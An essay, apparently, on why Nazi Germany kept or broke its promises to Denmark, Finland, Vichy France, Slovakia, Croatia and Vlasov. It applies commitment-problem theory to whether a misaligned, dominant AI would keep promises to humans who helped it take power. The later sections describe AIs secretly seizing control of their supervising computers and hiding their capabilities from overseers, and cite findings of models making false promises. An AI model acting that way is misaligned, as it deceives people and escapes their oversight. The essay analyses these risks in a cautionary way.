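On the morning of 9 April 1940, German envoys handed nearly identical memoranda to the governments in Copenhagen and Oslo. In the copy addressed to Norway, the Nuremberg Trials Project's *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), Germany promised to protect the country for the duration of the war and threatened to break any resistance. It also declared that it had no intention of infringing Norway's territorial integrity and political independence "now or in the future". The envoy in Copenhagen gave Denmark the same guarantee and added, according to a Nuremberg transcript on PHDN, that Germany would not interfere with Denmark's internal government.

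The Danes had little reason to believe this, because Germany had signed a non-aggression pact with them in May 1939 and was breaking it as the envoy spoke. But Germany then kept most of its promise to Denmark, while Hitler appointed a Reich commissioner in Norway about two weeks later.

Denmark and Norway allow an unusually close comparison, because the Nazis ranked both peoples as Germanic and the same ministry made both promises on the same day. The Danish government gave in after a few hours of fighting and stayed in office. The Norwegian king and government rejected the German terms, fought on for two months and then left for London. A German official could fairly have said that only Denmark had accepted the offer. By accepting it, the Danes also gave Germany something to lose, a working government that kept order. The comparison is not perfect, since Norway's long coast mattered more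 to the German navy and gave Germany more reason to want direct control.

Germany acted on its promise of territorial integrity to Denmark on the day it invaded. About 30,000 ethnic Germans lived in North Schleswig, just north of the border, and their Nazi organisations wanted the border moved. *Nationalkamp i nazimens skygge*, a Danish study of the region's Nazi parties, cites a note written that day by Werner Lorenz, who ran the SS office for ethnic Germans abroad. Lorenz wrote that, because of the promise, the minority must not raise the border question. This was a real concession, since Hitler had used German minorities as a pretext against Czechoslovakia and Poland.

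Denmark could not have defended itself, but it had productive farms. The historian Joachim Lund calculated that Danish exports met 10 to 15 per cent of Germany's demand for food and up to 90 per cent of its demand for fish, Times Higher Education reported. Lund thinks Germany used the Danish economy much more efficiently by letting the Danes run it than it would have by confiscating goods. Danish officials and farmers' organisations controlled production and rationing themselves. Germany would have needed a large staff to replace them, and farmers might have produced less for an occupier who confiscated their pigs.

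The Danish Nazis lost the most from this arrangement. Their leader, Frits Clausen, had won 1.8 per cent of the vote in 1939. In the autumn of 1940 German officials discussed putting his party in power, and in early 1942 Hitler said he wanted Clausen to eventually replace the Danish king. But in March 1943 Germany let Denmark hold a parliamentary election. The parties of the governing coalition took 95 per cent of the vote and Clausen's took 2.1. Germany then stopped funding him. *Frits Clausen*, a study of his failure, notes that a "leadership council" replaced him in 1944. The Social Democrats, who disliked Nazism, had got far more from Germany than Clausen did, because Germany needed them to run the country.

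Germany did not fully keep its promise to Denmark, and it interfered more as time went on. The National Museum of Denmark describes the Danish leaders' strategy as preserving as much self-determination as they could while accommodating German wishes. They avoided a customs and monetary union Germany proposed in the summer of 1940, helped by German business interests that also disliked the idea. In 1941, under German pressure, they interned Communists, banned the party and joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against Communism. In the autumn of 1942 Hitler took offence at the king's curt thanks for his birthday greetings, and Ribbentrop demanded a new government that included Nazi sympathisers. The Danes accepted a prime minister the Germans wanted, Erik Scavenius, but kept the sympathisers out.

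The arrangement broke down in August 1943, when the Danish government withdrew over the crackdown Germany demanded, according to the Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943*. On 29 August German troops attacked the Danish barracks. Ten days later Werner Best, who had moved from Paris to become Germany's representative in Denmark, proposed using martial law to deport the Danish Jews. Hitler approved nine days later, according to USHMM. Until then, Bjerre writes, Danish cooperation had protected even Danish Jews living elsewhere in Europe, and at least 45 of them moved to Denmark in the first five months of 1943. Best soon worried about the political consequences and told a German colleague, Georg Duckwitz, about the plan. Duckwitz warned the Danes, and most of the Jews escaped to Sweden.

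Denmark probably had less bargaining power over Germany than it had seemed to have. Danish civil servants stayed at their posts after the government stepped down, and economic relations with Germany continued largely unchanged until the end of the war. Germany could therefore have broken its promise earlier without losing all the food Denmark supplied. But Germany could not have known this in 1940 and had little to gain by testing it.

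### Finland

Finland had its own army, but in 1939 that was not enough to interest Germany. In a secret agreement that August, Hitler left Finland to Stalin. When the Soviet Union attacked in November, Germany gave the Finns no help and obstructed arms deliveries from other countries. In the summer of 1940 Hitler began planning his own attack on the Soviet Union, for which Finnish territory and soldiers would be useful. He let arms deliveries to Finland resume in August. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Berlin and asked Hitler to let the Soviet Union act against Finland as it wished. Hitler refused.

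Finland also depended on Germany. The Finnish historian Henry Oinas-Kukkonen points out that Germany controlled Finland's sea routes and the supplies it needed, and promised it arms and protection against the Soviet Union. But when Finland joined the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, it fought under its own commanders and for its own war aims.

Three weeks later, according to Bormann's notes, Hitler said that Germany should prepare the annexation of Finland "with great caution". He also knew that the Finns wanted the area around Leningrad, and said that he would raze the city and then give them the area. He was thus planning both to enlarge Finland and to end its independence. He needed to be more careful there than in Galicia or the Crimea, which had no army of their own and no neutral press watching.

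Finland eventually broke its word to Germany. In June 1944, during a large Soviet offensive, the Finns asked for more weapons and troops. In return, Ribbentrop wanted them to commit to staying in the war. On 26 June, President Risto Ryti promised in a personal letter to Hitler not to make a separate peace without German approval. Germany sent help, and the front held. Ryti resigned on 1 August. His successor, Marshal Mannerheim, considered the letter binding only on Ryti, and Finland stopped fighting the Soviet Union in September.

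The Finns then had to drive the Germans, their former partners, out of Lapland. But Finland survived the war as a sovereign state, without foreign occupation. Kivimäki (2021), in *Three Wars and Their Epitaphs*, notes that the Soviet Union was the only other warring country in continental Europe to do so.

Having an army did not always protect Germany's partners. German troops occupied Hungary in March 1944 to stop its government from leaving the war. Hungary bordered the Reich, whereas most of the German troops in Finland were in the far north, with the Finnish army between them and Helsinki.

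### Slovakia and Croatia

Germany gave the Slovaks and Croats states because this helped it break up larger countries. In March 1939 Hitler wanted to destroy what was left of Czechoslovakia, so he told the Slovak leader Jozef Tiso to declare independence or be left to Hungary. Germany promised in a treaty that month to protect Slovakia's independence and borders for 25 years. Slovakia agreed to align its army and foreign policy with Germany's and to let German troops into a zone in the west. Hungary attacked from the east on the day the two governments signed the treaty in Berlin, and Germany let Hungary keep some of the land it took.

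When Germany invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941, it wanted a Croatian government that would free its divisions to move to the Soviet border. It first approached Vladko Maček, who led the largest Croatian party. He declined, so Germany accepted Ante Pavelić, who led the Ustasha, a small fascist movement. In May Pavelić had to give Italy much of the Croatian coast. German and Italian troops stayed in the country.

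In both cases Germany promised something it wanted anyway. Hitler had no plans to settle either country with Germans, and abolishing their governments would only have given him more territory to police. The two states are therefore a poor test of whether Germany would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

Slovakia had some freedom to refuse to deport Jews. It deported about 58,000 in 1942, then stopped that October, and Germany did not force it to start again for almost two years. In late August 1944, part of the Slovak army joined an uprising against Tiso's government. German troops occupied the country, and the deportations resumed. Germany had left the matter to the local government but took control when that government could no longer keep order, as it had done in Denmark a year earlier.

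### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers a general explanation of why agreements like these are fragile. Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides should prefer some settlement. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement, which is called a commitment problem. If one side is going to be stronger next year, it will have a reason to demand more then, and it cannot make a binding promise now not to. One of Fearon's examples is Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin some small islands because it feared he would use them to press for more.

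Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several causes of war that seem different are all forms of this commitment problem. The danger is greatest when power shifts quickly and greatly. The side losing power would need a large share of the future gains to accept a peaceful settlement, but the rising side cannot be trusted to keep providing it.

Fearon and Powell's reasoning about war also applies to a promise from a strong party to a weaker one. The strong party will keep its promise if the gain from breaking it (*G*) is smaller than the value of the cooperation it would lose (*C*) plus any penalty (*P*), or *G* < *C* + *P*. The penalty might be retaliation, or the loss of other partners who hear about the breach.

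Suppose that an occupier promises a local leader a reward that will cost it 40 units to provide. The other numbers are also invented.

| | While the occupier needs the leader | After it can do without him |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise (*G*) | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation lost (*C*) | 60 | 10 |
| Penalty (*P*) | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Kept, because 40 is less than 65 | Broken, because 40 is more than 15 |

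The occupier could break its promise without having changed its mind about the leader or the reward. If the leader's help was worth 100 to the occupier, and giving it cost him 30 for a reward he valued at 70, the bargain would have left the occupier 60 better off and the leader 40 better off. But if he has to help first, he will probably lose 30 and get nothing, so he should refuse, and both sides miss out on those gains. They could rescue the bargain by splitting it into small exchanges, or by finding someone who could impose a penalty of more than 30 for a breach.

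This describes the Paris Protocols of 1941 quite well. Darlan refused to open Dakar until Germany made concessions, Hitler refused to make any until France had proved useful, and neither got what he wanted. Franco also stayed out of a bargain whose rewards depended on German goodwill after the war.

The theory is less good at explaining why so many collaborators kept their side of the bargain before Germany kept its own. Some overestimated their value to Germany. Others, like Quisling, had no one else to turn to, so they accepted poor odds that Germany would keep its word. Their cases also show that *C* measures only the help a partner would actually withdraw, however valuable his help is. For Quisling, *C* was close to zero.

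The French armistice shows how Germany's conduct could change with what it stood to gain or lose from a breach. Vichy withheld nothing in response when Germany absorbed Alsace-Lorraine. But Germany left the southern zone and the fleet alone for more than two years, because a breach there might have driven the ships and the African colonies to join the British. In November 1942 Vichy lost control of French North Africa, and Germany occupied the southern zone and then Toulon. By then Germany also had more to gain from occupying the south, since Allied troops across the Mediterranean could threaten the coast. Nobody can tell how much of the decision was due to Vichy's weakness and how much to the new danger.

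### Vlasov refused

Germany turned General Vlasov down when he might have been useful and accepted him when it was too late. Catherine Andreyev tells the story in *Vlasov and the Russian Liberation Movement* (1987). Shapiro and Bernstein (2022), in *Nazi Conspirator, Russian Patriot*, point out that her father belonged to an anti-Communist émigré group. They think she passes over Nazi sympathies and crimes among Vlasov's men, and that many memoirs by people around him are self-serving. These are reasons for some caution about her picture of his character, more than about her account of what the Germans decided.

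Vlasov's first sponsors were officers in the German high command's propaganda department. In December 1942 he signed a political programme, the Smolensk Declaration, for a Russian committee that existed only on paper. The Germans would not let its members travel to Smolensk. Rosenberg allowed aircraft to drop the text only on the Soviet side of the front, but a friendly officer arranged for the pilot to drop it on the German side too, as if by mistake. Large numbers of letters to the committee arrived in Smolensk.

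In the spring of 1943 the army sent Vlasov on two tours of occupied Russia. He was reluctant to go because he had nothing to promise, but he drew large and enthusiastic crowds. At Gatchina, near Leningrad, he said that the Germans were his hosts for now and would one day be honoured guests in a free Russia. Himmler was furious that a "subhuman" would invite Germans anywhere, and told Hitler. Keitel ordered Vlasov back to a prison camp, but the army instead kept him under virtual house arrest in a Berlin suburb.

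Hitler settled the question on 8 June 1943, when he told Keitel and General Kurt Zeitzler, the army's chief of staff, that Germany would never build up a Russian army. He called such an army "a phantom of the first order". Part of the stenographer's record survives as *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler* (1943). Hitler preferred to use Russians as workers, to replace Germans needed at the front. He wished he could send 30,000 to 50,000 deserters to the coal mines, and feared that without more coal Germany would eventually be unable to make ammunition.

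According to Andreyev, Keitel and Zeitzler hid from Hitler how many Soviet citizens were already serving in the German army. Afterwards Keitel told Rosenberg that Germany could still use Vlasov's name in propaganda, but that nobody should take his programme seriously.

Hitler said "never", so he was not putting off a decision until final victory. His racial views and his need for labour explain the refusal better. Rivalry among the agencies also worked against Vlasov. Rosenberg wanted to surround a weak Russia with dependent states, so he distrusted Vlasov as a Russian nationalist, even though Rosenberg's own ministry might have used Vlasov against the SS. At the same conference Hitler repeated at length an administrator's complaint that people wanted to give Ukrainians high schools when they needed cobblers. He was presumably quoting Koch, who had visited him three weeks earlier.

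Vlasov had very little to bargain with. Between 800,000 and a million men from the Soviet Union were serving with the German forces, but they were in scattered units under German command, so he could not withdraw any of them. His only threat was to go back to a prison camp. He made that threat several times, but his colleagues talked him out of going, partly because they expected opportunists to take his place. Shapiro and Bernstein argue from Soviet trial documents that he mainly wanted safety, comfort and a career. If they are right, Germany could probably keep him without giving him an army.

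Hitler was also afraid of armed Russians. A commitment problem can work in both directions, and Vlasov could not guarantee that an army would keep obeying Germany once he had one. Von Geldern's *The Vlasov Movement* describes how his soldiers helped the Czechs drive the Germans out of Prague in May 1945, two days before Germany surrendered. Hitler had been right to doubt their loyalty, though by then Germany had given them little reason to be loyal.

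The CIA's *Soviet Defection to the Germans in World War II* (1952) describes front-line propaganda from the summer of 1943 that promised Soviet deserters they could enlist to fight Stalin. It worked for a time, but the Germans turned the deserters away, or used them as labourers or on other fronts, and Soviet soldiers soon heard about it. In September, after reports that some of the eastern troops had gone over to the partisans, Hitler wanted to disband all the eastern units and send the men to mines and factories. His generals persuaded him to move them to western Europe instead, where men who had volunteered to fight Stalin waited for the British and Americans.

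### Vlasov accepted

The SS revived the plan. Gunther d'Alquen, who edited its newspaper, had concluded from his time on the eastern front that German treatment of the population was a mistake. In the summer of 1944 he persuaded Himmler to meet Vlasov, although Himmler had reportedly called Vlasov a "Bolshevik butcher's apprentice" the year before. The attempt to kill Hitler on 20 July delayed the meeting until 16 September. When Vlasov asked about an SS pamphlet that had portrayed his people as subhuman, Himmler replied that every race had its subhumans.

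Himmler approved a Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia, a manifesto, and divisions under Vlasov's command. Vlasov came away expecting ten divisions, but the Germans soon made clear he would get two, and perhaps a third. At the ceremony in Prague on 14 November, a German representative called him an ally. Himmler sent a telegram, but Hitler sent nothing. Vlasov took command of two incomplete and badly equipped divisions on 28 January 1945.

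Germany needed more soldiers after losing hundreds of thousands of men in Belarus and France that summer. After the July plot, Himmler took charge of the army's reserves and recruitment at home, so he could provide divisions himself. He may also have wanted to keep Rosenberg from controlling Vlasov, because people around Himmler argued that Rosenberg's eastern ministry would otherwise take over the project.

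By then Germany also had much less to lose from the concession. In 1943, accepting an independent Russia would have meant giving up land that Germany held and planned to settle. By the autumn of 1944 the Red Army had retaken nearly all of it. In a surviving draft agreement, probably from the office of Gottlob Berger, the SS recruiting chief, Vlasov's movement even gives up its claim to the Crimea, although Germany had already lost it that May.

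Vlasov himself had gained no new bargaining power. He still depended on the Germans for food, weapons and permission to travel, and could not go over to anyone else. This probably explains why they gave him only two divisions instead of ten, even after Himmler had agreed.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | When Germany should have conceded something | Cases that fit | Cases that fit poorly |
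|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to commit before final victory | When waiting would hurt Germany, or the promise ruled out nothing Hitler wanted | Slovakia and Croatia; the offer of an alliance to Vichy in November 1942 | Vlasov in 1943, when Hitler said "never" |
| Racial plans | Where Hitler and Himmler did not want the land | Slovakia and Croatia; the refusals in Ukraine and Lithuania | Denmark; Finland; the lack of a peace with France |
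| Rivalry among agencies | When an agency that wanted a local partner was in control | Denmark under the Foreign Office; Vlasov under Himmler | Hitler's refusal to ease terms for France in 1940, though most of his agencies favoured it |
| The war economy | When a partner left in place would yield more than direct seizure | Denmark; Hitler's preference for Russian workers | France in 1940–41, when Germany could have cut its charges cheaply; Ukraine |
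| Bargaining power | When the partner could withdraw something that Germany needed | Finland; Denmark; the French fleet until November 1942 | Slovakia and Croatia; Vlasov in 1944 |

Bargaining power fits the kept promises better than any of the original four explanations, but it is easy to apply too generously, because one can always find some source of strength in a partner that did well. One should therefore judge a partner's strength without looking at the outcome, for instance by whether it had an army, a working administration, another side to turn to, or goods that Germany could not easily seize. By this test Vichy was fairly strong until November 1942, since it had a fleet, an empire and at least the possibility of moving towards the Allies. Yet it never got a peace treaty, or even permission to move back to Paris.

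One possible reason is that bargaining power protects what a partner already has better than it wins anything new. Vichy kept its fleet and colonies for more than two years, and Denmark kept its parliament. When they asked for more, Germany could ignore them, and to press the demand they would have had to carry out a threat that hurt them too. Pétain, for example, would have lost the unoccupied zone if he had sent the fleet to the British.

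A more serious objection is that bargaining power explains when Germany gave way but not what it wanted. A weak partner is safe if nobody wants to harm it. Neither Slovakia nor Ukraine could have stopped Germany, but Germany wanted to settle Ukraine and had no use for Slovak land. A full account of when Germany kept its promises must therefore also explain what it stood to gain by breaking them.

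This objection is correct, and the other explanations cover much of what bargaining power leaves out. Germany planned to settle or absorb the lands of the Ukrainians, Poles, Czechs and Dutch, so it stood to gain by refusing them independence. In France, it gained by keeping an old rival weak and, increasingly from 1942, by taking French money and workers. These aims are causes in the sense that they gave German leaders a reason to refuse or break a bargain. The wish to keep France weak belongs to none of the four explanations, though Hitler's refusal to commit himself helped to do so.

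Because the collaborators were weak, Germany lost little by betraying them, but their weakness gave it no reason to do so. Rivalry among the agencies mostly played the same role. It kept disappointed collaborators hoping and helping, so Germany lost even less by refusing them.

Hitler's refusal to commit himself is harder to classify as a cause. It was one in the autumn of 1940, because he could not promise Morocco to Spain without risking the loss of French Africa. In most other cases he used it to pursue aims he already had, and it worked only as long as the collaborators kept serving while they waited. Without a peace treaty, Germany could charge France what it liked, which later gave Hitler another reason not to sign one.

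Hitler's need for a country's help mattered as much as his plans for it. He wanted to annex Finland and to replace the Danish king with a Nazi, but he put off both plans while he needed the two countries' help. He had similar plans for the Netherlands, where Mussert led an unpopular party that depended on German protection. Mussert could not have taken his support to the Dutch government in London, which regarded him as a traitor, so Hitler could give him a title without letting him form a government.

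## What each explanation implies about a dominant AI's promises

AI safety researchers have described a situation somewhat like Mussert's. An advanced AI system might end up misaligned, with goals that conflict with those of its builders, and might try to take power. If it needed human help, it could offer a reward. Its helpers would then have to judge whether it would still deliver the reward once it had become a dominant AI, meaning a system or group of systems able to get its way against human opposition.

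### Offers, treaties and contracts

The researcher Carl Shulman described such offers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, AI systems have secretly taken control of the computers meant to supervise them. They can invent technology, but they have few robots or factories, and people could still destroy the server farms they run on. So they approach governments that are behind in AI, perhaps North Korea's, Russia's or China's, and offer them the technology to catch up. In return, they ask for workers and sites to build robots and server farms that the AIs will control.

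Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that the AI could warn each government that another would accept if it refused, and could back up the offer with threats, such as a biological weapon. It could also argue that it had nothing against humans, and that giving its helpers a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly". Shulman did not predict whether the AI would keep its word, but thought its promises "might even be true" and that people would find it hard to tell.

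*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a less extreme case, in which misaligned AIs are about as capable as humans and neither side dominates. In its model, each side gets 3,000 points if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have preferred peace.

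A treaty could not solve this, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property and make contracts that courts enforce. Humans might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each deal would be small enough for a court to handle, and the prospect of many more deals would give both sides a reason not to attack. Peace would still not be certain, since a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too.

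Helping an AI take power is much more like the treaty than the small contracts, because if the AI succeeded, no court could make it keep its promises.

### Rewards due after victory

Hitler put off political settlements until final victory. If that is why the collaborators got so little, an ally should put little trust in a reward that is due after the AI has won. By then the ally has already given its help and can neither withdraw it nor punish a breach. Benefits that the AI delivers beforehand matter much more. Shulman told Patel that there would obviously be "trust issues", which the AI could reduce by providing immediate benefits that the ally could check. For instance, a government could test a new drug before it let the AI build anything.

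An AI might reward collaborators in advance more readily than Hitler did. He would have had to give up grain, prisoners or land that he wanted himself, whereas an AI could copy a design using almost no resources. It might also be in more of a hurry. Hitler usually thought he could wait, but Shulman suggested that some AIs would act early because later generations of AI might replace them.

Advance payment would only partly protect the ally. The technology the AI hands over might contain hidden flaws that later let the AI take control of it, which is one way Shulman imagined humans losing control of their own armies. Splitting the bargain into small exchanges would not help much if one of them was decisive. Suppose a government trades ten server farms for ten inventions, and the seventh farm makes the AI safe from attack. The government can insist on payment for the first six, but once it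 hands over the seventh, it depends on the AI's goodwill.

The ally may not know which farm is decisive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a highly capable AI will hide its abilities if humans would stop it once they found out, provided that it loses little by hiding and such AIs are not too common. In this model, even an AI that cared about people would hide its abilities if it wanted to continue. Concealment would therefore not prove that the AI meant to cheat, but it would still keep the ally from knowing when to stop.

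An AI could also promise the same reward to two rivals. It could give both of them the same weapon design, but it could not make each of them stronger than the other. Hitler had the same problem with Tunisia, which he promised to Italy while letting the French hope to keep it.

### Whether the AI's goals leave room for the ally

Nazi racial plans ruled out a Ukrainian state however useful the Ukrainians might have been. An AI's goals could rule out what its allies want in the same way. If it wanted to run as many computers as possible, every field and power station an ally kept would be a loss to it. Such an AI could sincerely trade over small things while it needed help, but could not sincerely promise anyone a permanent country of their own. An AI with a limited goal, such as staying in operation, might have no such conflict. Similarly, Hitler had no plans for Slovak land, and Slovakia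 kept its state for years.

Outsiders might be unable to tell which kind of AI they were dealing with. Vlasov could read the SS pamphlet that portrayed his people as subhuman, but an AI's allies might have no such evidence of its goals. Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI learns its goals indirectly in training, and that these goals may fit the developers' intentions during training but not in new circumstances. An AI could therefore behave well for years, with no secret plan, and still turn out to have a goal its allies could not accept once it had the power to achieve it.

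The comparison with Nazi Germany is misleading in one respect, because the Nazis despised some peoples and wanted to absorb others, while an AI need not have any view of its allies. It could ruin a country without ill will to get energy, or leave it alone out of indifference. Training might also have given it some real concern for people. Hitler's treatment of the Slavs is poor evidence about any of these possibilities.

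### Which system made the promise

Abetz could hint to French ministers that the occupation would become milder, but he had no power to make it so. An AI negotiating with an ally would be in a similar position if other systems, or later versions of itself, made the decisions.

Current models already make promises they cannot keep, though about trivial things. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a call back from staff. They first tested four fairly small models that had no tools for carrying out such requests and no information about their own limits. In 45.9 per cent of replies, these models promised something they could not do or falsely reported that they had done it. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent.

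The promise of a call back most resembles Abetz's hint. Tang and colleagues note that an agent cannot commit somebody else just by saying so. When the researchers told the smaller models what the models could not do, failures fell by almost half, so many of these promises probably came from ignorance rather than deceit. A system able to seize power would presumably know its own abilities, but it would still need some way to bind its successors.

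Competition between AIs could make this harder. In Mohseni's model, AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than those that leave some to humans, unless their expected loss from getting caught exceeds the share that the generous AIs give away. Suppose generous AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch a selfish AI 40 per cent of the time and take half of what it has. Its expected loss is 20 per cent, so selfish AIs die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as selfishness spreads. With these numbers, selfish AIs take over once they make up more than half of the population.

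An AI might also have far less internal rivalry than Germany, where the SS and the Foreign Office wanted different things. Identical copies of one system might share goals and honour one another's promises, at least until someone changed the copies. If a single AI held all the power, it would be more like Hitler than like his quarrelling ministries, and its ally would worry mainly about what the AI wanted.

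### When the ally's help loses its value

An AI that valued people only for what they produced, as Göring valued the French, would pay them only while it needed their work. Germany needed foreign workers until the end of the war. Patel recalled Shulman's argument that conquerors usually have a reason to spare a population, since much of a territory's value lies in its people, but that AIs might not have this reason. Shulman thought an AI would become much more dangerous once it had a small stock of machines that could rebuild a whole industry without human workers.

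Salib and Goldstein think human work could keep its value for a long time. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might gain by hiring them to maintain its servers, if this freed its limited computing power for something more valuable. Economists call this comparative advantage, and use it to explain why productive countries import things they could make more efficiently themselves. The advantage would last only while the AI was short of something, such as computing power, that its human workers did not use up. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would do little good if the advantage ran out.

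Mohseni calculates how much such trade could secure for humans. In the model, humanity and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *x* be the share that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI, and *θ* the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them. Let *γ* be the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of the AI's full output. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than before only if

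*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

If an AI can produce a share *θ* of its output alone, it would lose 1 − *θ* if people stopped cooperating, so it would give up at most that much to keep their cooperation. Suppose humans need 10 per cent of the resources. If the AI can produce 70 per cent of its output alone, cooperation is worth 30 per cent to it, so there is room for a deal even if humans cannot damage the AI. If it can produce 95 per cent alone, cooperation is worth only 5 per cent, and there is room for a deal only if humans could destroy more than another 5 per cent. Even where there is room for a deal, an AI that bargains hard enough can push humans below what they had before.

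In this formula, human strength comes from the cooperation people can offer and the damage they can do, which are much the same things that protected Denmark and Finland. Mohseni adds that several groups offering the same help will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Shulman's AI would rely on this competition when it warned a government that others were ready to accept. The SS did much the same when it sponsored DeVlag against the VNV. Governments that wanted better terms would have to bargain together.

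Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that as AIs become more capable, they will need humans less and the damage humans can do will shrink relative to what the AIs produce. AIs might still need humans if new tasks for humans kept appearing. In most of the model, Mohseni also treats all humans as one party and all AIs as another, and examines whether humanity ends up better off than before AI. A human ally of the AI might settle for much less. A government that expected the AI to win anyway would compare the AI's offer with defeat, and a small group of helpers would need only a tiny share of the world's resources.

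### If paying costs almost nothing

The best reason to think a dominant AI would keep its promises is probably that it could satisfy a few helpers by giving up very little. To free Norway, Hitler would have had to give up a province he wanted and control of a long coast. A dominant AI, by contrast, might run such a large economy that it would hardly notice what it spent to keep its helpers rich. Even a slight concern for people, or a wish to make other bargains later, could then be enough for it to keep its word.

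A dominant AI would still need some reason to break a promise. But after victory it might lose nothing by breaking one, so even a tiny gain could be enough.

Mohseni works out how much an AI that no longer needs humans would have to care about them. The AI gives human welfare a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and gives its own goal the rest. For humans to be at least as well off as before AI, the weight must be at least

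*α* = *κx* / (*κx* + *b*),

where *κ* is what the AI can produce with all the resources and *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. The table applies the formula to invented values.

| What the AI can produce (*κ*) | Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share humans need (*x*) | Minimum weight on human welfare (*α*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times | 10% | 0.61 |
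| 1,000 | 10 times | 10% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.61 |

The exact weights depend on the units, so only the comparison between the rows means much. When the AI becomes more productive and humans do not, it has to care about them almost to the exclusion of its own goal. When both become more productive, humans need a smaller share, and the required weight stays the same. Mohseni therefore accepts that growth makes people easier to satisfy. But growth gives no reason to satisfy them to an AI that does not care about them at all, and people will always need some land, food and energy.

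The argument also depends on the AI having goals it can never satisfy. Mohseni agrees that an AI might leave humans alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. The historical cases cannot show which kind of goals an AI is more likely to have. Hitler wanted a lot of land, but not all of it, and he had no use for most of France.

*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a different reason for an AI to stay loyal. It proposes that the law grant AIs secure ownership of the computers they need and of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A violent takeover would then be a wasteful and risky way to get what an AI already had. The same legal system would protect AIs from each other, so an AI that broke its agreements with humans would also weaken its own protection.

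This seems plausible for a world with many AIs of similar strength. It is less reassuring if one AI has defeated the others, because it would not need protection from them. Mohseni also objects more generally to relying on law once humans have lost their power. Somebody would have to enforce the law, and if the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on whether it cared about them.

### How an AI might bind itself

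Quisling had no way to check what Hitler meant to do with Norway. An AI might be able to offer better evidence of its intentions, or make its promises hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines both possibilities for states. In its scenario, the United States is about to acquire AI that would let it overpower its rivals. The rivals might attack first unless they believed the United States would not threaten their survival.

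Patell and Guest discuss costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal uses some kind of cost to reveal a state's intentions or change what it will have reason to do later. They take four types of costly signal from international relations research.

| Costly signal | When the state pays | Example | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise that puts its reputation at stake | A dominant state may not need its reputation |
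| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | A state that plans to cheat will pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | The same |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | Leaving assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than the gains from cheating |

In ordinary disputes, a sunk cost can separate a serious state from a bluffer, because the bluffer is less willing to bear it. Patell and Guest argue that this does not work when a state may be planning to overpower its rivals. Such a state has even more to gain from their trust than an honest one, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless. An AI could likewise give its allies generous gifts for years and still betray them.

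Leaving assets with a third party, known as escrow, is more promising because a party that breaks its promise loses them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An AI could do something similar by running on servers inside its ally's territory. But the AI would still need to have something valuable to lose after victory, when it could build more servers, copy itself elsewhere or take the old ones by force.

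A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible to break the promise. For example, a country might build AI systems that can't design a decisive weapon, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. Patell and Guest note that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. The other side would also have to check that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no secret ones. Even a system with these limits might help build a successor without them, so the guarantee would have to cover each new generation.

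An AI might be better able than a government to meet some of these conditions. It could give an ally a copy of itself to question and test, which no dictator can do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AIs that let others verify limits on their future conduct, for instance by handing their remaining decisions to a successor. If an ally could be sure that the successor would keep the bargain, the AI would have solved a problem that Darlan and Hitler could not solve in 1941, when neither would make the first large concession.

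The ally would have to understand what it was inspecting. An AI clever enough to build a trustworthy successor could probably also build one that only looked trustworthy, or keep another system hidden. Mohseni makes a similar point about any device meant to hold an AI to its word, and adds that humans and the AI would have to bargain over the device's terms. Humans would get better terms while they could still stop the AI than afterward.

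Patell and Guest are cautiously hopeful about partial measures. The United States would have great difficulty reassuring rivals who were certain it would become dominant, but in practice they would probably doubt whether dominance was possible, or whether the United States wanted to destroy them. Reassuring them somewhat might then be enough to prevent a war. People deciding whether to help an AI should ask for more reassurance than a rival state needs, because the state only has to decide not to attack, while they would be helping to create the power they feared.

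### Promises in a market simulation

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models keep promises to each other. In the experiment, models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, usually four to a game. The paper examined 2,583 emails that 13 models exchanged over 20 games. It classed about 12.6 per cent of them as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices.

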